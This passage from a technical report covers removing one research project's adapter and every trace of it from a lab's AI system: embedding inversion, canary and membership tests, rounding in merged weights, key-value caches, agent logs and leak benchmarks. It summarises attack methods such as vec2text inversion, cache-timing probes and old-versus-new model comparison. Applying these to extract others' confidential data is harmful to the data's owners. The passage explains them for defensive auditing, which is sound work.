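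A third-party summary of *AC-LoRA* on Papernotes describes a single index of all the compartments' embeddings, each labelled with its adapter. It also says that if the best match for a query lies outside the user's permissions, the system displays a notice that more relevant information may exist. If the lab deleted adapter k but left its records in such an index, the notice could keep appearing whenever somebody asked about the closed project's subject, and a rival team could use it to find out what the project had worked on.

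### Recovering text from embeddings

Attackers can recover short texts from their embeddings, though some organisations store embeddings in place of text on the assumption that nobody can do this. According to the summary of earlier work in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), attackers recovered 50% to 70% of a sentence's words in 2020, and by 2023 they recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

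In the 2023 attack, vec2text, one model guesses a text from the stored vector. The attacker embeds the guess with the same encoder, a second model compares the two vectors and revises the guess, and these two steps repeat. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied this attack to two commercial encoders and an older open one, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

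| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Guessing may account for part of the health figures, since many of those instructions follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", and the study did not test an attacker without the embedding. But the attack made at most five corrections and did not search widely among alternative guesses, so a more determined attacker might recover more. Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which anyone who seriously wants a lab's research could afford.

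A later attack, described in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), needs no training for the particular encoder and takes about 30 seconds per email on one processor. The paper tests it on the openings of real emails from Enron, the energy company. GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions, depending on the encoder, leaked at least something about the original. That is a low bar, and the wording was often garbled. But the reconstruction of one email about a picture included both the place named in the subject line, St. Lucie, and the sender's hope that the picture would make money. For a research project, the name of a method and the direction of a result could be enough to reveal a finding.

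Adding random noise to the vectors is a poor defence. In the same experiments, mild noise hardly affected the attack, while noise strong enough to halve its accuracy made the embeddings useless for search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) removes noise from the vectors before inverting them and scores about 154% higher than vec2text on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences.

All of these experiments inverted the embedding of a single text, usually a short one. They don't show that anyone could recover sentences from AdapterSwap's clouds or from an average over thousands of documents. Encoding a long report as one vector also loses detail. An index with a vector for every passage is much more vulnerable to inversion, and Elaasar and Lopes advise giving stored embeddings the same access and retention rules as the text behind them. The lab should therefore delete project k's embeddings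 on the same day as its adapter, including the copies it kept for refitting a retriever. It should then rebuild the index from the other projects' embeddings, because some search indexes group records into clusters computed from the whole collection, and those clusters remain after the records are deleted.

### Canaries in the base model

A lab can use canaries to check whether its shared base model was trained on a project's documents. Canaries are invented codes inserted into the documents before the project starts. If the base model later assigns a higher probability to one of these codes than to similar codes that nobody used, it must have trained on text containing that code.

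Exposure is the usual measure. The tester ranks the true code among a set of possible codes, using the probability that the model gives to each. If there are N candidates and the true code has rank r, then

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

With 10,000 four-digit codes, exposure reaches 13.29 when the true code ranks first. A model that has never seen the code ranks it in the top half about half the time, so typical exposure by chance is 1. Ranking first is strong evidence of contamination, because this happens by chance only once in 10,000 tries.

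Low exposure is much weaker evidence that the base is clean. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, varied how canaries appeared during fine-tuning. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify bank customers' questions, and some training answers included a secret code. When the code was blacked out in the question, median exposure reached the maximum after 16 appearances. When the question also contained the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64. The model had learned to copy the code from the question, so it could produce the code without memorizing it.

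This could mislead a lab that updates its base on agents' logs. Suppose a log contains a project report with a canary in the prompt, followed by an answer that repeats the canary and adds a finding supplied by adapter k. If the lab trains the base to produce the answer, the base can copy the canary from the prompt without memorizing it, but has to learn the finding. The canary test would then detect no leak, even though the base had learned the finding. The lab should also plant canaries in documents that train the adapter but never appear in a prompt.

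Exposure also depends on when canaries appear in training. With eight appearances per canary and a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 for early canaries and 13.29 for late ones. With a declining learning rate, the order reversed, and late canaries had a median exposure of only 1.32, which is close to chance. The other canaries in the training data also affect exposure. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, and 13.29 when some other canaries appeared more often.

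Pretraining weakens the signal further. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted test questions in pretraining data four times each and found that the questions' effect on scores shrank as training steps increased. Less conspicuous markers are also easy to miss. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compared five kinds, including rare words, invented technical phrases and unusual word order, and detected only 51% to 60% of the markers.

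Canaries also have to be copied along with the secret to reveal a leak, but a researcher who summarises a result in an email would leave out the four-digit code. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) uses a planted behaviour instead of a planted fact to test whether a developer used private documents in later reinforcement learning. A document carries a random marker, and the accompanying query tells the model to insert a pattern, such as a string of emoji, whenever it sees that marker. A model that later does this without the instruction has probably trained on those exchanges. This method suits contamination through logs, but it would not detect a memo in the pretraining text.

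### Membership inference and older bases

Membership inference needs no preparation, because it tests for the real documents instead of planted codes. The strong version takes a lot of compute, because the tester trains many reference models, some with a given document and some without it, and checks which group the suspect model's loss on the document resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for this purpose, with up to about a billion weights each, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

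Results are reported as AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training document higher than a random outside one. Guessing gives 0.5. For models that saw each document once, as is common in pretraining, AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Training a small model twice on half the data raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The test's scores did not correlate with whether a document's text could be extracted, so a weak signal doesn't mean the text is safe from extraction.

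A project has many documents, though, so weak signals from each can be combined. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.553 means the two groups' averages differ by 0.19 standard deviations. With 3,000 project documents and 3,000 comparison documents, that difference is about seven times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be chance. This works only if most of the 3,000 project documents reached the base model, because averaging would hide the signal from a single document.

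Choosing the comparison documents is harder. If the lab uses reports written after the base model's training ended, the test may respond to their newer vocabulary and topics. Hayes and colleagues point out that this flaw undermines earlier studies with AUCs around 0.8. To have a fair comparison group later, a lab could instead pick a tenth of each project's documents at random and keep them out of all training and logs.

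The strong test is rarely worth running at full scale. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack, and a lab with enough compute to train its base model 128 times could instead retrain it once without the documents. Attacks that use no reference models need less compute but often do little better than guessing.

The most practical check is to compare the suspect base with one that the lab finished before the project began. The older base can produce the project's results only by inferring them from public sources. A newer base may score higher because it is more capable, so the lab should also test both models on control projects that it is confident never reached either one. For example, if the older base answers 10% of questions about project k correctly and the newer one answers 31%, while scores on the control projects rise from 12% to 15%, the lab can attribute 18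 points of the 21-point rise to contamination.

Those 18 points could have an innocent cause, such as a public paper on the same subject that appeared between the two training dates. The comparison can also miss knowledge that direct questions don't bring out, which the lab can look for by sampling many answers to each question or by giving both bases the same relearning test. None of these methods would reliably detect a general skill that the newer base picked up from the project, because a better base is expected to have better skills anyway.

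### Repairing a contaminated base

| Remedy | Training required | What else the lab loses | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a base from before the project | All remaining adapters | Everything the base has learned since | Exact removal |
| Replay base training without the documents | The base from the point where they first appeared, then all remaining adapters | Nothing | Exact removal, if the lab finds every affected document |
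| Approximate unlearning of the base | A short further round | Usually some general ability | None |

If the lab goes back to an older base, it doesn't have to find the contamination. A base finished before the project's first document existed can't contain the project's documents or a paraphrase of them from somebody's weekly summary. No trace of Dₖ remains in the resulting system, though it is not quite the system that would have existed without the project, because the lab would still have updated its base on other data.

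The lab still has to retrain the other adapters because it trained them on the contaminated base. They depend on C and no longer fit the base's weights. Retraining them takes far less compute than pretraining. Fleshman and colleagues trained each of their adapters on a single processor, whereas Falcon's developers used 384 to pretrain the 7-billion-weight base.

Replay, which Abdullah X tested in *Unlearning at Scale*, keeps what the base learned from other data. The lab can restart from the last checkpoint before the first unwanted document appeared, so the amount of training it repeats depends on how early that document came. If the unwanted documents were all in a final update on logs that made up 2% of training, the lab repeats that 2%. Pretraining text is usually shuffled, so the first of m unwanted documents appears on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through. The lab then repeats about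 half of pretraining to remove one document, and about 95% to remove 20.

Approximate unlearning takes much less compute, but it suits this architecture badly. The other adapters also learned from the contaminated base, and unlearning the base doesn't change them. If the lab retrains them on the unlearned base, it will be tuning on retained data, which restored knowledge of the forgotten images in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers. A new adapter for a harmless project might therefore restore knowledge of project k whenever it is active, so the lab would have to repeat its tests with each adapter attached.

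The choice depends mostly on how the documents got into the base. If they came in through a bad update on logs, the lab should go back to the previous base, because the update was probably small and little else is lost. If a few documents were in the original pretraining text, there may be no earlier base worth returning to, and a full replay could cost millions. Most labs would then use approximate unlearning and leave the documents out of the next base. That is defensible for an internal secret, but it would breach a contract like the partner's. Keeping a copy of the base from before every update makes exact removal possible more often. At two bytes per weight, a copy of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes.

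## Adapters merged into the base weights

Operators often merge an adapter into the base model to make it run faster. A server that keeps the adapter separate has to multiply by W₀, multiply by A and B, and add the results. After a merge, it multiplies once, by W₀ + (α/r)BA. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a single run, the model took 5.6% longer to process a prompt and 24% longer to generate the answer with a separate adapter. The gain can be smaller. The video generator in *Sol-H3* (2026) took 24.8 seconds with merged weights and 26.3 with a separate adapter. Merging also produces one ordinary model file that any serving program can load.

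Deleting the adapter's file has no effect on a merged model, because the served weights already include the adapter's update. If the merged model is an extra copy and W₀ is still on disk, the lab can destroy both the copy and the adapter, and the deletion is exact. If the lab overwrote W₀, it first has to recover W₀, and the obvious method to try is subtracting the adapter's update from the merged weights.

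### Subtracting the adapter

In exact arithmetic, subtracting the adapter's full update, P = (α/r)BA, from the merged weights restores the base weights, since (W₀ + P) − P = W₀, but computers round. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next, so neighboring values are 0.00390625 apart between 0.5 and 1, and 0.001953125 apart between 0.25 and 0.5.

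Because of rounding, subtracting a merged update can change a weight that the merge left unchanged. If a weight is 0.5 and the update is 0.001, their sum, 0.501, is closer to 0.5 than to the next storable value up, so the merged model stores 0.5. When the lab later subtracts 0.001, it gets 0.499. Storable values are closer together below 0.5, so this result rounds to 0.498046875 rather than back to 0.5.

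Subtracting the adapter returns most weights to their old values. Rounding in the merge shifts a weight by at most half a step, so after the subtraction the weight lies within half a step of its starting point and rounds back to it. This can fail for weights that equal a power of two or that the update pushes past a power of two, because the step size changes there. Weights smaller than their update are especially likely to come back wrong, because the merge stores them with the coarser steps of a larger number.

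The errors depend on the adapter, so they carry some information about it. Anyone who has the original W₀, which may be a public model, can find them by comparing the two files. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, about 131,000 weights sit exactly on a power of two if the weights are spread evenly over the 128 values. For each of these, the comparison gives at most one bit, which shows whether the update fell in a range that subtraction fails to undo. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix also has about 131,000 weights, usually of 16 bits each, so these bits can hold at most a sixteenth of the adapter's information. They probably hold much less, because most of them will be the same. Small weights that subtraction restored incorrectly provide some additional information.

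Nobody appears to have measured what an attacker could learn from these errors. An attacker seems unlikely to recover a research finding from them, and they are probably too small to affect the model's answers. But the restored file is not bit-identical to W₀, and a partner whose contract forbids keeping anything derived from its data could reasonably object.

### What survives the merge

Rounding can destroy much of a small adapter during the merge. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, merged a deliberately small adapter into a 120-billion-weight model in bfloat16. The median update was 1.5% of a rounding step, and only 2.6% of the weights the adapter covered changed. The merged model kept 34% of the update, measured by its norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

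A lab can't treat this loss as deletion. The surviving share rose from 7% early in training to 38% at the end, as the adapter grew, and an adapter trained for many passes over a project's documents is probably larger still. The surviving part can also have a large effect. Sandha and colleagues took the rounding into account when training their adapter, and the third that survived raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 60.7 to 69.1.

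Because of the rounding, tests of a separate adapter don't fully describe the merged model, so a lab that wants to know what a merged file reveals about a project has to test that file. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 fine-tuned models in merged and unmerged form. Only three met the criteria fixed in advance, which required the two forms to give the same answer to at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and to differ by at most two percentage points on three main measures.

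### Quantizing after the merge

Quantization makes subtraction even harder. The NVFP4 format stores each weight as a 4-bit code, which is multiplied by a scale shared across a block of 16 weights. To merge an adapter, a program has to expand the codes into ordinary numbers, add the update, and compute new codes and scales. Updating one weight can change its block's scale, and therefore the stored values of the other 15 weights, so the lab can't restore the weights one at a time.

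Li and colleagues merged adapters this way, rounding to the nearest value. The table gives percent accuracy on Banking77, which tests how well a model sorts bank customers' questions by topic. The last two models use MXFP4, a similar 4-bit format.

| Model | Base alone | Separate adapter | After merging and requantizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.6 | 92.8 | 69.5 |
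| gpt-oss-120B | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 |

After the merge, Qwen3-30B returned to its original performance, but its weights may still hold traces of the adapter that a quiz would miss. In a check of 140,000 blocks, the original block was the best 4-bit fit to the updated weights 99.4% of the time, so a program that always picks the best fit would still change the other 0.6%. How much of the adapter's gain is lost also depends on the rounding method. On Llama, GPTQ, which adjusts its rounding using sample text, kept 94% of the gain, compared with about 15% for simple rounding.

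Li and colleagues' Scale-QLoRA makes such merges reversible. It leaves every 4-bit code unchanged and trains only the scales, rounding them to storable values throughout training. The operator can undo the merge by subtracting the rounded change that the merge applied, and the researchers confirmed that this restored every byte.

Abdullah X limits the guarantee of exactness to the number format used in training and excludes models quantized afterwards. A lab that wants a 4-bit model can instead quantize the base first, treat the result as its W₀, and attach separate adapters to it. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes such a system, with one read-only 4-bit base and 42 megabytes of adapter weights in separate files. Keeping the adapter separate did not measurably slow text generation. If the lab quantizes with GPTQ, the calibration text must not come from any project's documents,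 or the base will depend on them.

### Further training on merged weights

Suppose a base weight is 1.0 and adapter k adds 0.5. The lab merges the two and then trains the model on another project's documents, which moves the weight towards 3.0. If training covers half the distance, the weight moves from 1.5 to 2.25, and subtracting the adapter's 0.5 leaves 1.75. Without project k, the weight would have moved from 1.0 to 2.0. The error, −0.25, is half of adapter k's update with the sign reversed.

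More training makes the error worse. If training had moved the weight all the way to 3.0, it would have ended there with or without project k. Subtracting 0.5 would then leave the weight at 2.5, too low by the full size of the update, because training had already erased the update's influence. In a real model, training overwrites some parts of the update and leaves others intact, so no single correction works for all the weights.

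Later training also doesn't remove the influence if the lab skips the subtraction. In a toy experiment, Abdullah X started from a checkpoint that had already learned from some of the unwanted documents and repeated the rest of the training without them. The resulting weights differed from those of a properly retrained model by up to 0.029. The lab has to return to W₀ and repeat the later training from there, as it would with a contaminated base.

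### Averaging several adapters

An operator may also combine adapters from several projects in one model:

W = W₀ + w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ

where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one. In exact arithmetic, the lab can remove project k by subtracting wₖPₖ and scaling up the others. This requires adapter k itself, so the lab must not destroy the file before it has finished the subtraction. The rounding errors are the same as with a single adapter.

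The operator can avoid the subtraction by keeping the average as an adapter. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) stacks the A matrices vertically and places the B matrices, each multiplied by its weight, side by side. The product of the two large matrices is exactly the weighted sum. Each project still has its own rows and columns, which the operator can delete without changing the rest. The drawback is size, because ten adapters of rank 64 become one of rank 640.

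Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately keeps the rank low but mixes the projects. For two adapters, and leaving out the constant α/r, the result is

¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Subtracting adapter 1's product, B₁A₁, leaves two cross terms that each contain one of adapter 1's two matrices. Merging adapters this way also caused a catastrophic drop in performance when Alipour and Amiri (2025) tried it with several merging methods on five language tasks in *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights*.

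Other methods are designed so that each adapter affects how the others are merged. For each weight, TIES-merging finds whether the majority of updates raise or lower it, then discards the updates in the other direction. Project k's adapter may determine which direction has the majority, and subtracting its update later does not restore the discarded ones. The lab has to repeat the merge from the other projects' separate adapters.

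A merged model may behave as if it includes adapter k even if k was never merged. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trained adapters independently, each to suppress a different topic, and merged all but one. The merged model still partly suppressed the missing adapter's topic. The missing adapter had no influence on the merged weights, so this effect reflects overlap between adapters rather than a failure of removal. A lab could see the same effect between the adapters for two similar research projects.

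A lab that averages adapters may also store a module that can separate them again. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, recovered over 95% of the individual models' performance from one averaged model by adding a module that predicts the difference between the average and each original. Because they trained the module on the originals' weights, their result does not show that the originals can be recovered from the average alone. The module is in effect a compressed copy of every original, so a lab that stored one would have to destroy it along with the adapter.

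### Compacting adapters into one patch

In *Unlearning at Scale*, the paper that states Guarantee G2, Abdullah X recommends compaction. When many small adapters accumulate and slow the model down, the lab periodically combines a set of them into a single low-rank patch and leaves the base weights unchanged. Whether the lab can still delete one compartment depends on how it makes the patch and what it keeps.

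Stacking the matrices keeps the compartments separable, but 20 adapters of rank 8 become a patch of rank 160, which needs as many multiplications as before. To save computation, the lab has to reduce the patch's rank, usually by keeping only the strongest directions of the combined update. Suppose adapter 1 changes one direction with strength 3, adapter 2 changes an unrelated direction with strength 2, and the lab compacts the two into a patch of rank 1. The patch keeps adapter 1's direction and drops adapter 2's. Subtracting adapter 1 would then leave nothing of adapter 2, although its project is still open. Subtracting adapter 2 would add its negative to the model, because the patch no longer contains it. The directions of real adapters overlap, so the patch contains mixtures of several projects' updates.

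The lab can therefore delete a single compartment only if it keeps the separate adapters and treats the patch as a temporary copy. Abdullah X's deletion procedure is consistent with this. It removes the adapter from the served weights and from "any compacted view", then optionally compacts the remaining adapters again. The lab should destroy the old patch and build the new one from the remaining adapter files. If it deleted the separate adapters to save space, it has to retrain them.

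Alipour and Amiri's own method has the same limit. It stores a small set of shared vectors and, for each adapter, a list of coefficients for approximately rebuilding that adapter from them. Deleting project k's coefficients removes the instructions for rebuilding adapter k but leaves the shared vectors, which the method computed partly from that adapter.

Compaction also undermines access control while the projects are open, because a user who activates the patch draws on every compartment in it. The lab should therefore compact only adapters that the same people are allowed to use.

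### Merging schemes built for exact removal

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, designed a merge that allows tasks to be removed later. They train a separate model for each task, average the updates into one model and discard the separate ones. To remove a task, they retrain its model and subtract the resulting update. This works only if the second training run reproduces the first exactly, which requires the same data, random seeds, software and hardware. The lab would therefore have to keep a partner's documents until deletion and then train on them again.

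Simply averaging hundreds of updates makes a poor model because the updates interfere with each other. The SIFT-Masks method reduces this interference by giving each task a mask, a list with one bit per weight that marks which weights the task changed. When a request for that task arrives, the system applies the averaged update only to the marked weights. Earlier methods computed the masks by comparing each task's model with the merged one, so every mask depended on every task. SIFT-Masks instead draws a random sign for each weight before training begins, and a task may either move the weight in that direction or leave it unchanged. Each mask then depends only on its own task's data and the random signs, so removing a task means subtracting its update and deleting its mask.

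The largest test had 2,500 tasks, each consisting of one Reddit user's comments, which a 700-million-weight model had to assign to the right forum.

| Method | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 0.86 | 95 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 0.82 | 3.01 GB |
| One adapter trained on all tasks | 0.74 | 38 MB |
| Plain average of the adapters | 0.59 | 38 MB |

Kuo and colleagues call the removal exact, and algebraically it is. But computers round the numbers, so adding 500 updates and then subtracting one can give a slightly different total from adding the other 499. An operator could avoid this by rounding each update to a multiple of a small fixed step and storing the total as whole numbers, which can be added and subtracted without rounding error.

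SIFT-Masks makes sense for a service with thousands of users who may each ask for removal, but the lab would gain little from it. The separate adapters in this test took 38 megabytes each, so 20 projects would need less than a gigabyte, and keeping them separate gives better accuracy and simpler deletion.

### Restoring the base by copying

A lab that merges adapters should keep an untouched copy of W₀ and record its hash before the first merge. To undo a merge, the lab replaces the merged weights with that copy and checks the hash. A match confirms that the restored weights are bit-for-bit identical to W₀.

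Abdullah X describes another way to restore weights exactly, using a stored patch that records which bits changed. Applying the patch a second time reverses the change without rounding. Before compression, the patch is as large as the model's weights, about 2.6 gigabytes for a model with 1.3 billion weights. Anyone who has the base weights could also use it to recover the merged update, so the lab would have to destroy the patch afterwards. A copy of W₀ takes no more space than the uncompressed patch and contains nothing from the project.

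Restoring W₀ does not remove merged copies stored elsewhere. *MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LUMoE that merges an adapter into a full copy of the base model, leaving the base intact. To save time, LUMoE caches the merged copy and checks the cache first when a later question needs the same adapter. Its adapters only teach the model to refuse questions on certain topics, so the cached copies contain no added secrets.

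If the lab used this design for its projects, the cached copy would contain the project's knowledge. The lab could delete adapter k, confirm the hash of W₀, and still have a model that answers questions about project k. There would be no error message, because the system would find the merged copy before it looked for the missing adapter. LUMoE can also merge several adapters when a question matches more than one, so a cached copy may combine project k with other projects. The lab would have to destroy every merged copy that includes adapter k, then use W₀ and the remaining adapters to rebuild any combinations it still needs.

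## Saved outputs, caches and earlier copies of the model

Destroying adapter k and every merged copy that included it does not affect the text that the lab's agents wrote to logs, notes and databases. If the agents worked on project k for a year, that text may contain much of what they knew.

### What a research agent leaves behind

The argument that adapter deletion is exact covered only the system's weight files, but a working agent has other parts. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes an agent as a model, an external memory, and functions that read from and write to that memory. For the lab's agents to match agents that never worked on project k, their memory has to match too.

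*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) lists what agents often store, including raw conversations, summaries, retrieved documents, embeddings and cached observations. It adds that an agent can recover a removed fact by searching for it, querying a database or following a link in an old transcript.

How long these records last depends on the lab's settings, so the table gives only the usual pattern.

| What remains | Who can read it after the deletion | How long it usually lasts |
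|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Engineers with access to the logs, and often the person who ran the agent | Weeks to years, depending on the log settings |
| Reasoning traces | The same people, if the lab records them | As long as the transcripts |
| Tool results | Anyone who can read the transcripts or the tool's own logs | As long as those logs |
| Summaries | Everyone who received them, including other teams | Indefinitely, in email and shared folders |
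| The agent's notes | Any later agent that loads the same memory | Until somebody clears the memory |
| Retrieval stores | Any user or agent whose permissions cover them | Until somebody removes the records |
| Code | Everyone with access to the repository | Indefinitely, because version history keeps deleted lines |
| Prompt and key-value caches | The operators of the server, and indirectly some other users | Minutes to hours in memory, longer on disk |

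Code is easy to overlook. If project k found a better way to train models, the training script is a complete description of the finding. Deleting the script from the current version of the repository does not remove it from the version history or from any copies colleagues have downloaded.

After the lab deletes an adapter, the weights no longer hold the finding, but an agent could still read it in an old note and repeat it in a new summary. This is the reverse of the "backflow" that *Agentic Unlearning* describes, in which a model regenerates a fact from its weights after someone has cleared it from the agent's memory. A clean-up that removes everything written before the deletion date would miss the new summary, so the lab should clear the notes before its agents go back to work.

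The partner's contract may not cover these records. It forbids keeping anything trained on the partner's data, and transcripts are saved text, not trained models. The lab could delete the adapter, keep a year of transcripts and still comply with the letter of the contract, even if it later used them to train a replacement adapter for another model. A partner that wants to protect its secret should name these records in the contract.

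### Key-value caches

When a language model reads a prompt, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. The server stores these vectors so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token of the answer. Many servers also reuse them when a later request begins with the same text.

The cache can reveal the prompt. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reconstructs users' inputs from stored caches in three ways: by working backwards from the model's known weights, by testing candidate texts for a match, and by getting the model to restate the content. Earlier work summarised in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) found that the cache of a single layer is enough to recover the prompt, because each entry corresponds to one token.

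Users can learn something from a shared cache without seeing its contents. If a server answers a request unusually fast, it may be reusing a cache from somebody else's identical text, so a member of a rival team could test guesses about project k's prompts by timing the replies. Restricting each cache to one user's session prevents this, but *CachePrune* (2026) notes that it also loses much of the speed benefit of caching. The lab could instead share caches only among people cleared for the same compartment.

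A passage's cache can contain information from the text before it, because attention mixes information from earlier text into the vectors of later tokens. During work on *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for reusing caches, the developers placed a name before a passage and stored only the passage's part of the cache. When they reused it, the model occasionally reproduced the name. The cache of a public paper may likewise carry traces of a secret briefing that preceded it in the prompt. The developers now compute reusable caches from each document alone.

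That precaution isn't enough for an adapter. While adapter k is active, its weights affect the keys and values, so even the cache of a public paper read on its own depends on Dₖ. A server can always recompute a cache, so the lab can empty all of project k's caches, including any on disk, when it deletes the adapter and lose only a little time.

### Agents with clean weights and a full database

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, measured how often an agent reveals a secret held in its weights, its prompt or a retrieval store. The secrets are the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of 5,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom the agent is supposed to forget. Each experiment puts the secrets in exactly one place, so any leak has only one possible source. The agent can search a collection of texts, look up a record and verify a detail. The benchmark reads six channels:

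- the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts
- the arguments that it passes to its tools
- those arguments together with what the tools return
- the search results
- the final answer
- a summary that the agent writes afterwards on request

A question counts as leaked if the secret appears in any channel. The table gives the percentage of leaked questions for Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning.

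| Where the secret is | Final answer only | All six channels |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.2 | 68.2 |
| Prompt | 19.2 | 22.3 |
| Searchable text | 20.3 | 60.2 |
| Records database | 83.2 | 85.5 |

When Yu and colleagues tested secrets stored in the prompt, the searchable text and the database, they ran the model without an adapter, and its weights had never learned the secrets. The lab's agents would be in the same state if the lab deleted adapter k and left everything else in place. In the tests, the agent still revealed the secret on 22% to 86% of questions.

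Tests of the weights can't detect these leaks. When Yu and colleagues asked the same clean model to pick the true detail from four options, it was right 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tests in the style of TOFU and of MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, also found no memorised secrets. The weights did hold none, but a lab that relied on these tests would have wrongly declared the whole agent clean.

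The rates depend on the model. Qwen3.5-9B leaked 99% of the secrets in its prompt, while Mistral-7B often refused to answer and leaked 5%. Yu and colleagues tested eight models through public interfaces, and all of them leaked from every source, on 16% to 100% of questions. Six of these models returned their reasoning as text. When the secret was in the prompt, this text contained it for at least 75% of questions, so reasoning logs need the same protection as answers.

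An agent that looks up a record in a database is doing its job, so a high rate doesn't mean that the model malfunctioned. The 86% shows how much knowledge stays available if the lab forgets to remove the project's documents. A more persistent questioner could get more, because the benchmark uses fixed questions with no follow-ups and does not combine fragments from different channels.

Filtering the output can hide a leak from a tester who checks only the final answer. Yu and colleagues tested StaR, which removes protected details from an agent's reasoning, with the records database. Leaks in the final answer fell from 83.2% to 46.3%, but the leak rate across all channels stayed at about 86%. In one run, the filter corrupted a birth date in the answer, but the database's reply, saved in the same transcript, still showed the correct date, 17 March 1999. After a deletion, the lab should therefore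 search the complete transcripts of test runs, not just the answers.

Comparing leaks before and after deletion can mislead in the other direction. In a control experiment, Yu and colleagues loaded an adapter trained on details of other people. The adapter damaged the agent so badly that 93% of runs ended in a formatting error, and nothing leaked. If project k's adapter had impaired its agents' use of tools, deleting the adapter could restore that ability, and the agents would then reveal more from the retrieval store than before.

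### Secrets in the weights

Yu and colleagues also tested unlearning methods on secrets held in the weights. They merged an adapter containing the secrets into the base model and applied twenty published methods to each of three models. None of the twenty demonstrably removed the secrets.

In 32 of the 60 combinations, the reason was that the agent failed to complete at least half of its runs on either the people to be forgotten or those to be remembered. These failures are weak evidence about forgetting, because Llama's agent already failed about half the time before unlearning. Most of the methods also train on plain questions and answers, which can disrupt an agent's ability to reason and call tools. Training in the agent's own format might have preserved more of that ability.

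Methods that left the model usable give better evidence. In a related test on Llama, Yu and colleagues used two versions of negative preference optimization and a method that trains the model to reply "I don't know". The three resulting models still picked the true detail from four options at least 95% of the time. A model retrained without the forget set picked it 11% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

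FLAT, a form of refusal training, performed best of the twenty methods on Llama. With FLAT, none of the six channels contained an exact secret, even when the researchers reworded the questions. But it also harmed answers about people the model should have remembered, and it broke the agent on the other two models. Yu and colleagues say that FLAT resists extraction, but they don't claim that it removes the knowledge. A different method came first on each of the three models, so a lab can't choose one based on someone else's results.

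ECO, which Yu and colleagues used as a reference point outside the twenty, suppressed leaks much more reliably. It replaces the name in a forbidden question with noise before the question reaches the model, so it works wherever the secret is stored. However, the secret stays in place, and the system needs a way to recognise forbidden questions. In these tests it had a perfect list. ECO also often caused the agent to look up the wrong person in the retrieval stores and reveal that person's real details, which the benchmark counts as a success. A similar filter at the lab could answer a question about project k with results from another secret project.

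O3 comes closest to adapter deletion. It kept the secrets in a separate adapter, and a gate switched the adapter off whenever a detector recognised a question about someone to be forgotten. With a perfect detector, the leak rate fell from 68.2% to zero, and answers about other people were unaffected. With a detector that was right only half the time, the rate was 34.8%, about half the original, as expected if the adapter is off for half the questions.

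Deleting the adapter switches it off for every question and needs no detector. Yu and colleagues did not test deletion, but the zero from O3 matches what the theory predicts when the secret has no other copy. If a secret is only in the adapter, deletion removes it, which none of the twenty methods did. Deletion does not remove a secret from the prompt or the retrieval store.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

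Exact unlearning's guarantee covers only the new model, not old copies. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, published at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) examined what an attacker can recover with access to both the old and new models. They assumed the attacker knows how each removed text begins. The attacker might have downloaded the old model while it was public, or saved its output probabilities.

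Write p_before and p_after for the probabilities that the two models give to the next token, and q for the probabilities in the removed texts. The attack rests on the approximation

p_before ∝ p_after^(1 − λ) · q^λ

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of training on the removed texts. The earlier model's predictions lie between those of a model that never saw the texts and the texts themselves. Anyone who has both models can therefore estimate q from the difference.

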